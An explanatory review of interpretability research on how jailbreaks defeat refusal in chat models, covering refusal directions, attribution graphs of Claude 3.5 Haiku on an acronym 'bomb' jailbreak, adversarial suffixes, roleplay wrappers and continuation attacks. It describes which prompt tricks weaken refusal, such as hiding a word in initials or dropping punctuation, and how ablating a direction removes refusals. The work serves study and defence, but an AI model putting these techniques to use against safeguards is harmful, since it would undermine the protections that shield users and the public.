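# What interpretability studies show about how jailbreaks bypass refusal in language models

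## How does a chat model refuse, and how can researchers see it happen?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Developers train chat models such as Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse, but users keep finding wordings that get an answer anyway. Much of the research on jailbreaks examines only prompts and replies, and reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. Interpretability researchers record the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and replying, work out what some of them represent, and change them to see whether the reply changes. This can show at which step a refusal failed.

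### From tokens to a refusal

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. Current chat models are nearly all transformers. For every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds to that vector twice. Attention heads go first: they copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Then an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), a bank of simple units called neurons, works on whatever is now at that position. If x is the stream at one position, a layer does this:

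x ← x + Attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Chat software wraps each message in a template whose tokens mark who is speaking. The template tokens after the user's request, called the assistant-start tokens, are the last ones the model reads before it answers, and researchers who study refusal often focus on them.

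Nothing in this architecture is specific to refusing. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on conversations. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The resulting refusals are formulaic, with openings like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so researchers can use the probability of a single first token as a proxy for the decision to refuse.

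### The refusal direction

Much of the later work starts from a subtraction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the residual stream at the assistant-start tokens. They averaged each set and took the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

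This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and assistant-start position. The researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. They found a refusal direction in all 13 open chat models they examined, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Two tests showed that the direction influences refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Removing it from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

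The projection of an activation onto the refusal direction measures how strongly that direction is present. In a made-up example, the residual stream has only two numbers and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An activation of (3, 4) projects to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and an activation of (3, −1) projects to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1. The first activation lies five times as far along the refusal direction as the second, even though both have the same first number. Vectors in a real model have many more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

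The difference between two averages is always a single vector, however many directions in the model control refusal. The experiment therefore shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but it can't show that there is only one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for other directions that behave as a refusal direction should, and then for whole regions of such directions. The regions they found are cones. In the toy example, suppose that (1, 0), (0, 1) and every blend of the two with non-negative weights controlled refusal. Then (0.6, 0.8) would be one of infinitely many refusal directions in a two-dimensional cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the team added dimensions, especially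 in small models.

The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Even when two directions were perpendicular, suppressing one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions count as independent only if suppressing either one leaves the other equally present in the activations at every layer. They found several directions that came close to meeting this standard and still affected refusal, and in Gemma 2 2B the effects added up when they suppressed several at once. That is decent evidence for more than one mechanism. However, they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the older averaged direction. The search may therefore have missed mechanisms that differ more, a weakness the team partly concedes.

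Models also refuse for different reasons, which is a simpler argument for expecting several directions. Arditi and colleagues had pooled all harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer and requests for abilities the model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and benign prompts rising together at about the same rate. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a statement of policy or a request for missing context. Removing a direction had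 a more selective effect. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused about 30 to 50 percent of requests in the non-safety categories.

"A single direction" therefore describes well how refusal changes when researchers push the model's activations, but it is a poor description of how the model represents different kinds of refusal. It also doesn't explain what in a request moves the activations towards refusal, which matters more for jailbreaks.

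### Attribution graphs

To answer that, researchers need to follow one prompt through the model's layers. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on how to do this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another and the next token for a single prompt. A feature is a unit of internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable concept.

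Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them seem to fire on several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. The Anthropic team therefore trained a replacement model, which reproduces the output of Haiku's MLP layers using 30 million features in place of the neurons. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the features inactive, so only around a hundred are active at a given token. The researchers label each feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.

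The replacement is a rough copy of the original model. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts that excluded easy predictions. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the features' output and the model's true activity but which nobody can interpret. With the error nodes in place, the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly, though it may still compute them differently.

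They also freeze the attention patterns, so each attention head attends to the same tokens, to the same degree, as in the original run. One feature's direct influence on another is then its activity multiplied by the weight of the link between them. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a feature for "ammonia" has activity 2 and its link to a feature for "toxic fumes" has weight 0.5. It then contributes 1 to the "toxic fumes" feature, whose total input is the sum of all such contributions.

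The resulting graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the parts that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold but loses a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explained. The researchers then sort the remaining hundreds of nodes by hand into groups of features with related meanings and similar roles, and the published diagrams show these groups.

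All of this describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the real one. In one of the paper's simpler cases, Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the graph has a group of "Texas" features between the two cities. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features inside Haiku and activated California features instead, the answer became "Sacramento". They had chosen the feature labels and groups before measuring the effect. Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic because of how the procedure holds the earlier layers in place, so the team gives most weight to changes in what the model writes.

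Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. Besides error nodes, the graphs have two limitations that matter for refusal. The attention patterns are frozen, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it. A graph also includes only features that were active, so it gives little help in explaining why a refusal feature stayed inactive. Four months after the Haiku case studies, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs.

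The case for a replacement model has since become less secure. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) have one main function, but calls this a working hypothesis and the audits behind it preliminary. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported related work from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire, and found it contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the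 Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" each time.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions this view. It counts how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, there could be too many to read. If the optimists are right, researchers can trace circuits in the original neurons without a replacement model, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have begun to do in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The Haiku findings would still hold to the extent that they rest on interventions in Haiku itself. Switching to neurons would not by itself solve the problem of frozen attention.

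### A refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or one for cleaning with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. No single word in the request is alarming, so the refusal must depend on a small inference. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal by working backward from the "I" in "I apologize".

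The features at the bottom of the graph represent the words themselves, such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", and the fact that a human is asking and the assistant has to reply. The word features activate a group of features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. That group activates features for harmful requests in general, which activate features for "the assistant should refuse", which make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I". The graph also contains features for warning the user, but the refusal and assistant features suppress them. The team guesses that safety training made the model favour a standard apology so strongly that it suppresses a warning that would have been a reasonable reply.

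Interventions in Haiku supported this fairly well. When the team suppressed the features for the specific danger, activity fell throughout the refusal chain and the model wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning. When they suppressed the general harmful-request features, the model didn't refuse immediately, but it wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement, because the features for the danger were still active. Suppressing the features for the human–assistant setting made Haiku open with a warning, which is consistent with those features inhibiting the warning.

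The same two-stage arrangement appeared beyond this one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement model's general connection strengths, which do not depend on a prompt, to see what feeds the harmful-request features, and found features for particular harms such as blackmail and assassination. These respond mostly to ordinary text like that in pretraining data, while the general harmful-request features respond mostly to conversations in which a human asks an assistant for something harmful. When the team trained sets of features on pretraining data alone, very few refusal features appeared. They suggest that pretraining gives the model many separate concepts of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects these to the general harmful-request features, which trigger the refusal. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the finished model and did not observe the connections forming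 during training. They also checked 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that regularly influenced refusals. These features fall loosely into several groups, which fits a cone better than a single direction.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar chain in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a related technique for extracting features. They picked out the features that mattered most for refusal in each of seven categories of harm. They took the features that appeared in all seven to encode refusal, and the rest to encode particular harms. When they turned down only the harm features, activity in the refusal features at the assistant-start tokens fell by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama, compared with 5 and 19 percent when they turned down random sets with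 a hundred times as many features. The sorting is somewhat circular, because the team had searched only among features that already lay close to the refusal direction. Still, the result offers another reason why one direction is too few, since recognising a harm and refusing it are separate steps and the second depends heavily on the first. A prompt can therefore weaken a refusal by keeping activity in the harm features low, without acting on the refusal features directly. This is roughly what happens in Haiku when a request hides its subject in an acronym.

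## Why did Claude 3.5 Haiku begin to answer the acronym request?

The jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced uses a four-word nonsense phrase whose initials spell "bomb". The prompt asks Haiku to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spell, answering immediately without thinking step by step. Haiku writes "BOMB", gives one sentence of information about making a bomb, and then writes that it cannot provide detailed instructions. Because Haiku first complies and then refuses in the same reply, the researchers could build graphs for successive words and look for what changed between the two.

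### The direct request

When a user asks outright how to make a bomb, Haiku refuses and suggests that anyone struggling with thoughts of violence talk to a counsellor or someone they trust. The graph for this refusal ends in the same harmful-request and refusal features as the one for bleach and ammonia, but different features lead to them. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, which in turn activate the harmful-request features.

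This refusal depends on the combination of "make" and "bomb". The jailbreak separates the two words, since the user writes "make" and Haiku writes "bomb".

### Spelling the word

The graph for "BOMB" suggests that Haiku spells out the hidden word without first working out what it is, so it begins to answer before it has assembled the whole request internally. Features for each word of the phrase combine with features for taking first letters, and together they activate features that favour a particular letter in a particular place, such as a B at the start. These features work in parallel, each raising the probability of the outputs that fit it, and Haiku writes "BOMB" because several of them favour it. Lindsey and colleagues found no point at which the letters were combined into the concept of a bomb. The whole word is available to Haiku only after it has written "BOMB", which then becomes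 part of the text that the model reads.

Haiku's spelling mistakes support this account without relying on the graph. In about 10 percent of outputs it writes something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO", although it almost always gets the first three letters right. A model that already had the word and was only writing it down should rarely misspell it. The mistakes also match an oddity in the graph, where the features for the final B do not raise the probability of "BOMB". Suppose, for illustration, that each letter feature gives one point to every output with its letter in the right place. If only the features for the first three letters add points, "BOMB" and "BOMH" both get three, and something else must determine which one Haiku writes.

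Ameisen and colleagues had traced a similar circuit for a harmless acronym, in which the model completes the initials of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Each word had a separate path to its letter. These paths influenced the output separately, but they also met in a feature for writing "DAG". Models therefore sometimes have a feature for the whole string before writing it, so the finding about "BOMB" may not hold for every acronym.

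The finding also rests partly on not detecting the word in Haiku's features, but the word could be represented in the error nodes, which nobody can read. The team found some faint activity related to danger before "BOMB". One feature active on the words "make one" responds most strongly to text about making weapons, though it also responds to making other things. Two features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals were active around the start of the assistant's turn, but only at about 2 percent of their level on the direct request. A less specific refusal feature reached 30 percent of its level. Haiku may therefore have some weak sign of danger before it writes the word, but these results give little reason to think it had decoded the request and decided to comply.

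### After the word

Once Haiku has written "BOMB", it has no more letters to piece together, but it still begins an answer by restating the request. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for the words of this restatement and found that Haiku produced them mainly by copying earlier text and following ordinary grammar. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, and the phrase "tell me how to make" had also activated features associated with recipes, but none of these led strongly to a refusal.

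A graph leaves out inactive features, so it could not show why the refusal features had stayed inactive. The researchers instead looked through the features at the "BOMB" token for any that seemed related to harmful requests or refusals. They found two plausible candidates, but at that token these reached only about 30 percent and 10 percent of their peak activation on the direct request.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes Haiku's answer to a failure to combine two parts of the request that are at different token positions. The instruction to explain how to make something is in the user's message, and "BOMB" is in the reply. To represent a request to make a bomb, the model needs attention heads to bring information about the instruction forward to the position of "BOMB", and apparently they don't. The "make a bomb" features are inactive at "BOMB" but active a few words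 later, once Haiku has written both ideas together in the phrase "To make a bomb".

To test this, the team switched on one of the "make a bomb" features at the "BOMB" token, at 10 times the level it reaches naturally in the later phrase. This activated the harmful-request features, and Haiku could refuse immediately. The team then switched on early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts, at the same token and at a range of strengths, but refusal never became the most likely outcome. Its probability rose from almost nothing to at most 6 percent, although Haiku sometimes refused before the next sentence.

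Strengthening the general bomb features didn't produce a refusal, so Haiku seems to have lacked the more specific idea of making a bomb. But the published test used a single "make a bomb" feature on a single prompt, and setting it to 10 times its natural level is a heavy-handed intervention. The test shows that Haiku's refusal mechanism would have worked if the combined idea had been present. It doesn't directly show that the attention heads caused the idea's absence, which the team inferred by comparing graphs.

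### Held to the end of the sentence

Haiku at first failed to recognise the request, but once it has written "To make a bomb", it seems to represent the idea of making a bomb and still usually continues answering. The two "making a bomb" features are then at roughly 80 percent of their level on the direct request, yet the probability that Haiku breaks off at this point with "I" and refuses is only about 5 percent.

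The outcome at this point can depend on a detail of the prompt that has no bearing on its meaning. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced one word of the nonsense phrase with another that had the same initial, Haiku refused here with high probability, even though the hidden word and the request were unchanged. Any account of this jailbreak has to allow for that sensitivity, which is also a good reason not to read the percentages as general facts about Haiku.

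Haiku's chances of avoiding the answer then change from word to word. After the next word, a verb, about 30 percent of completions still avoid answering by mentioning unspecified chemicals or explosives and declining to go further. Such completions nearly disappear once Haiku has named a first ingredient. The researchers examined the plausible alternatives at each later position by hand and found that Haiku was very likely to continue its list until a full stop ended the sentence or a comma ended the clause. They take this to mean that Haiku's tendency to keep a sentence grammatical and consistent suppresses the refusal.

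Haiku refuses at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". In the graph for that word, harmful-request features combine with "new sentence" features, which are active on full stops and similar tokens. The harmful-request features get their input from the "making a bomb" features on Haiku's own earlier words. A competing group of refusal features, also in the graph, suppresses "However" and promotes an abrupt refusal beginning with "I".

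On this evidence, the new sentence seems merely to give Haiku a convenient place for a contrasting word. The team tested the idea by clamping the "new sentence" features to zero, that is, holding them there whatever the rest of the model did. They did this in two ways:

| Condition | Most likely next word | What Haiku does |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | "However" (59 percent) | Refuses |
| "New sentence" features at zero, attention frozen | "I" (81 percent) | Refuses more directly |
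| "New sentence" features at zero, attention free to change | A word that continues the answer (98 percent) | Keeps complying |

With attention frozen, the result fits the graph. The "new sentence" features had been promoting "However", and without them Haiku refuses in the other way. But when the attention heads can respond to the change, the refusal disappears. The features must therefore also influence where some heads attend, which the graph missed, and the refusal depends on that influence. They may cause certain heads to copy information about the harmful request from earlier tokens, but the experiment doesn't identify the heads or what they copy.

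The researchers also tested the role of sentence boundaries through the prompt, by asking Haiku to leave out punctuation. This made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, and in the published example Haiku answered without switching to a refusal. The result is consistent with the intervention, but the extra instruction also changes the prompt in other ways.

### A disguise that failed

A follow-up in the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a prompt almost the same as the acronym one, except that it gave the word as four separated capital letters. Haiku refused, although the researchers had chosen the prompt as a halfway point between the direct request and the successful jailbreak and expected it to push Haiku some way towards complying. If Haiku refuses only when it represents the making of a bomb, a disguise should either hide that idea or leave the normal refusal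 in place, but this one did neither.

The graph for this refusal shows a familiar sequence in which Haiku puts the letters together, the bomb features become active, and the harmful-request and refusal features follow. But the team found no features specific to making a bomb. The word "make" gave only weak support to one early harmful-request feature, and the bomb features mostly fed into the harmful-request features directly.

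This gave the researchers a prediction they could check without looking inside the model. If "make" hardly matters, replacing it with "detect" should leave the refusal in place, even though a question about detecting bombs is harmless. Haiku did still refuse, in nearly the same words, and wrote that it does not give advice about creating explosives. It also refused a plain question about detection when the only unusual thing was the spacing of the letters. The replies fall into this pattern:

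| Form of the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refuses | Answers |
| Separated letters | Refuses | Refuses |
| Acronym | Begins to answer, then refuses | Answers |

Separating the letters made Haiku more likely to refuse than it was with an ordinary question, whether or not the request was harmful. Anyone comparing only the original replies would have seen two refusals and probably assumed they had the same cause.

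The researchers also traced why Haiku mentioned "creating" explosives to a user who had asked about detecting them. In the graph, Haiku combines the concept of a bomb with the fact that it is already refusing, and fills in a harmful activity that fits the sentence. When the team strongly suppressed the features for writing "bomb", Haiku instead declined to help identify or detect particular people or groups. When they suppressed the refusal features, it named bomb detection, the user's actual subject. Having opened with a refusal, Haiku seems to have completed the sentence with something it would normally refuse. It kept refusing because of the same pressure to stay grammatical that had kept it answering the acronym request.

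These findings don't explain what set off the refusal. The bomb features cannot be the whole cause, because one of the main ones is more active on the normally spelled question about detection, which Haiku answers. When the team traced the early harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that separated letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text to support this. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

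Ameisen and colleagues had run into the same obstacle with a request, written in scrambled letters and capitals, for malicious software. Haiku refused it, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. The researchers suggest that the replacement model can't reproduce the original model's activity well on text so unlike its usual input. This weakness matters for studying jailbreaks because many of them depend on strange text. The acronym prompt may have been easier to trace because it consists of ordinary words with normal spelling.

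The follow-up also gives a reason for caution about feature labels. In the published examples, one feature in the bomb group seemed to be specifically about making bombs. When the researchers wrote more varied prompts, it responded more strongly to a question about the slang meaning of "bomb" than to "How to make a bomb", and about equally to a piece of computer code that used the word as a name. The published examples had come from too narrow a collection of text. The main test on the acronym prompt depends on the distinction between features for bombs and features for making bombs. The two kinds had different effects in that test, so the distinction is probably real, but the labels may not describe it exactly.

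### Tracing the attention heads

Both unexplained steps in the acronym case involve attention: the failure to connect "BOMB" with the user's instruction, and the effect of a new sentence on refusal. The method that Kamath and colleagues introduced in July 2025 is meant for questions of this kind. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the activity at the current token (the query) and at the earlier one (the key). The method breaks that score down into pairs of features:

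score = sum over all pairs of (query feature's activity × key feature's activity × weight of the pair)

The attention score also includes terms for whatever the features fail to capture. Suppose a query feature has activity 2, a key feature has activity 3 and the pair's weight is −0.5. The pair then contributes −3 to the score, which makes the head less likely to attend to that token. How much the head attends there also depends on the scores of the other tokens, so a single score is only part of the explanation.

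Applying this method to the acronym prompt could show which features at "BOMB" should have drawn attention to "make one", and whether anything counteracted them. Kamath and colleagues instead applied it to tasks such as repeating a name, finding an opposite and answering multiple-choice questions.

Researchers applied the method to refusal a few months later, in the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. In most cases a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option, so Haiku seems to have had the information without using it. Certain attention heads normally attend to the correct option and copy its letter forward. A feature for refusing and offering an alternative interacted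 with harm features on the earlier tokens, which lowered these heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing that refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent.

That is good evidence that refusal features in Haiku can change an answer by changing what attention heads attend to, an effect the original graphs leave out. But it comes from a case where the refusal mechanism was active and interfered with an answer, so it does not by itself explain why the mechanism stayed inactive in the acronym case.

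Luger, Kamath and colleagues have since released a tool for examining what individual attention heads do across many kinds of text (*HeadVis*, 2026). One head they studied in Haiku, taken from the multiple-choice work, does more than select answers. It seems to pick out whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what it will write next. A head that matters on the acronym prompt could also have a more general role that is hard to guess from one jailbreak. None of these attention studies returns to that prompt, so the heads behind Haiku's delayed refusal remain unidentified.

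## Do other jailbreaks hide the harm, weaken the refusal or outcompete it?

On the acronym prompt, Haiku at first did not recognize the full request, and then it kept answering until the sentence ended. Studies of other jailbreaks, mostly in small open models, suggest three possible failures. The model may not represent the request as harmful, it may represent the harm but produce only a weak refusal signal, or it may produce a reasonably strong refusal signal that the tendency to continue the text still outweighs. The reply can look the same in all three cases, so researchers have to measure harm and refusal separately inside the model to tell them apart.

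### Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a harmful request. In the 2024 paper that introduced the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues tested one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. They ran each of 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the model's activity aligned strongly with the refusal direction on the unchanged requests, and random strings made little difference. The adversarial suffix reduced this alignment to about the level of harmless requests.

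The team then identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix added, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

The random strings show that not just any extra text would have had this effect. But the team studied only one suffix in one model, and did not test whether restoring the heads' attention would restore the refusal. It is also unclear whether the suffix hid the harm or weakened the refusal because, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, the direction they call "refusal" could stand for harm or danger. They note that in earlier work by Andy Zou and others, by contrast, suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

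### Harm without refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in Llama and Qwen chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. The model has processed the whole request by the first position, so a difference between the two should reflect what it computes over the template tokens.

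At each position, the team located two clusters of activity, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered, and compared the model's mistakes with them. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the last assistant-start token, the mistakes grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. These requests contained no jailbreaks, so even in ordinary use a model can represent a request's harmfulness correctly and still respond wrongly.

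The harmfulness direction is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. But adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that they have different functions.

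The team therefore designed a reply inversion task, which asks the model whether a request could cause harm and tells it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, and a harmless one for a word of refusal. The examples that Zhao and colleagues give follow this pattern:

| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
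|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

A reader objected to the interpretation of the last column. "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it, so perhaps the direction only promotes the words that models use when they refuse. The team largely agreed. They replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, that the effect may be shallow, and that the direction promotes whichever words express refusal in a given context. Without the two prescribed answers, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes still answer something like "No".

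The objection weakens part of the test. If the refusal direction makes the word "No" more likely, an unchanged "No" about the cake doesn't show that the model still represented the cake as harmless. The evidence about the harmfulness direction is better, because adding it produced "Certainly", and a direction that only promoted refusal words would not do that.

After separating the two signals, the team scored each jailbreak prompt by which cluster its activity was closer to at each position. The refusal scores were low overall, but the harmfulness scores were still high for some jailbreaks. Those attacks seem to weaken the refusal without hiding the harm. This doesn't hold for every jailbreak, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery had found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) that successful jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal in most of the models they studied.

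Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It correctly flagged 75 percent of the prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 through persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text, flagged 17.8 percent. So in most of these cases, Qwen2 complied even though its own activity carried the harmfulness signal. In the other quarter, the detector may have been wrong, or the persuasion may have hidden the harm from Qwen2.

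### Roleplay

A roleplay jailbreak states the harmful request openly but wraps it in a persona, a scenario and instructions about the reply. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four such wrappers and tested them on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 percent of harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. With one, the refusal rate averaged over the four wrappers was at most 10.4 percent.

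The team paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. They call the average activity on the harmful requests minus the average on the benign ones the contrast. It measures how differently the model represents the two. They computed it for plain requests and again for wrapped ones, and then asked how much of the plain contrast survived:

score = (wrapped contrast · plain contrast) ÷ (length of plain contrast)²

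The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the plain contrast is (4, 0), so its squared length is 16. A wrapped contrast of (3, 1) gives (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) ÷ 16 = 0.75, so three quarters of the plain contrast remains in its original direction. A wrapped contrast of (0.4, 1) gives 1.6 ÷ 16 = 0.10.

Chowdhury and colleagues computed the score over the tokens of the request and again over the assistant-start tokens, using two standard collections of harmful requests. In the late layers of the three models that sometimes kept refusing under roleplay, they found these ranges:

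| Benchmark | At the request, refusal fails | At assistant start, refusal fails | At assistant start, refusal holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The score at the request was about as high when refusal failed as when it held, so it does little to predict which requests the model will refuse. The score at the assistant-start tokens, however, differs with the outcome. This pattern looks like weakened refusal rather than hidden harm. The team calls it safety-relay attenuation, where the "relay" is the proposed link between how the model distinguishes harmful from benign requests and how it decides to refuse.

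As the team points out, the architecture explains part of the pattern. Information travels only forward, so instructions after the request can't change the activity at the request. Only the persona and scenario text before it could have disturbed the contrast there. Comparing refused requests with those the model didn't refuse is therefore more informative at the assistant-start tokens. Some groups of requests that the model still refused had fewer than ten requests, but the gap remained when the team left the small groups out.

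Some of the measured change could also come from a difference in the prompts. In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a short system message (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation), and the wrapped ones did not. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, so neither kind of request had one, yet its AdvBench scores show the same pattern. They were 0.80 at the request, and at the assistant-start tokens they were 0.11 when refusal failed and 0.26 when it held. The missing system message therefore can't explain the whole effect, although it may have changed the size of the effect in Llama and Qwen.

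To test whether the weakened contrast matters, the team added the missing part back at the assistant-start tokens without changing the prompt. This "repair" raised refusal to 100 percent in several cases, but the team tested it on the same requests they used to build it and reported the best result from many layers and strengths. In Qwen3 14B, it restored nearly all refusals under one wrapper but raised refusal by only 0.2 percentage points under another. The test shows that activity at these tokens can control refusal under roleplay, but the results overstate how reliably it does so.

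In a related intervention, the team shifted the assistant-start activity towards its average for requests without the scenario text. They built the shift from one set of requests and tested it on another. All four models complied with fewer harmful requests when the wrapper had no persona. But refusals of benign requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The shift seems to make these models more likely to refuse in general, without restoring their ability to separate harmful requests from benign ones.

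In Llama 3.1 8B, the team also traced part of the effect to three attention heads in one middle layer. When they replaced these heads' outputs at the assistant-start tokens with those from the same prompt without its scenario text, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads had no comparable effect. The team suspected that the three heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but the results also varied between wordings of the same instruction, so it is still unclear what the heads respond to.

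### The pull to continue

A refusal also competes with other text the model might write next. In a continuation jailbreak, the attacker arranges the prompt so that continuing the text means answering the request. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied one such attack on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It compared two arrangements of the same harmful request and the same cue to continue. The models usually refused one arrangement and answered the other much more often.

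The team copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run to the other and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved. Most heads had little effect. They then switched off the most influential heads individually. If the attack succeeded more often without a head, they called it a safety head, and if it succeeded less often, a continuation head. Finally, they multiplied the outputs of three heads of one kind by five. In Llama, the attack success rates changed as follows:

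| Benchmark | No intervention | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

These results are to be expected if refusal and continuation compete. But the team had already sorted the heads by their effect on attack success, so the direction of the results is not very surprising. A control makes them more convincing. A defence built from these heads cut attack success on JailbreakBench from 26 to 11 percent, while the same method with random heads cut it only to 24 percent. Still, the experiments don't show that either set of heads suppresses the other, since the two sets could push a reply in opposite directions without interacting.

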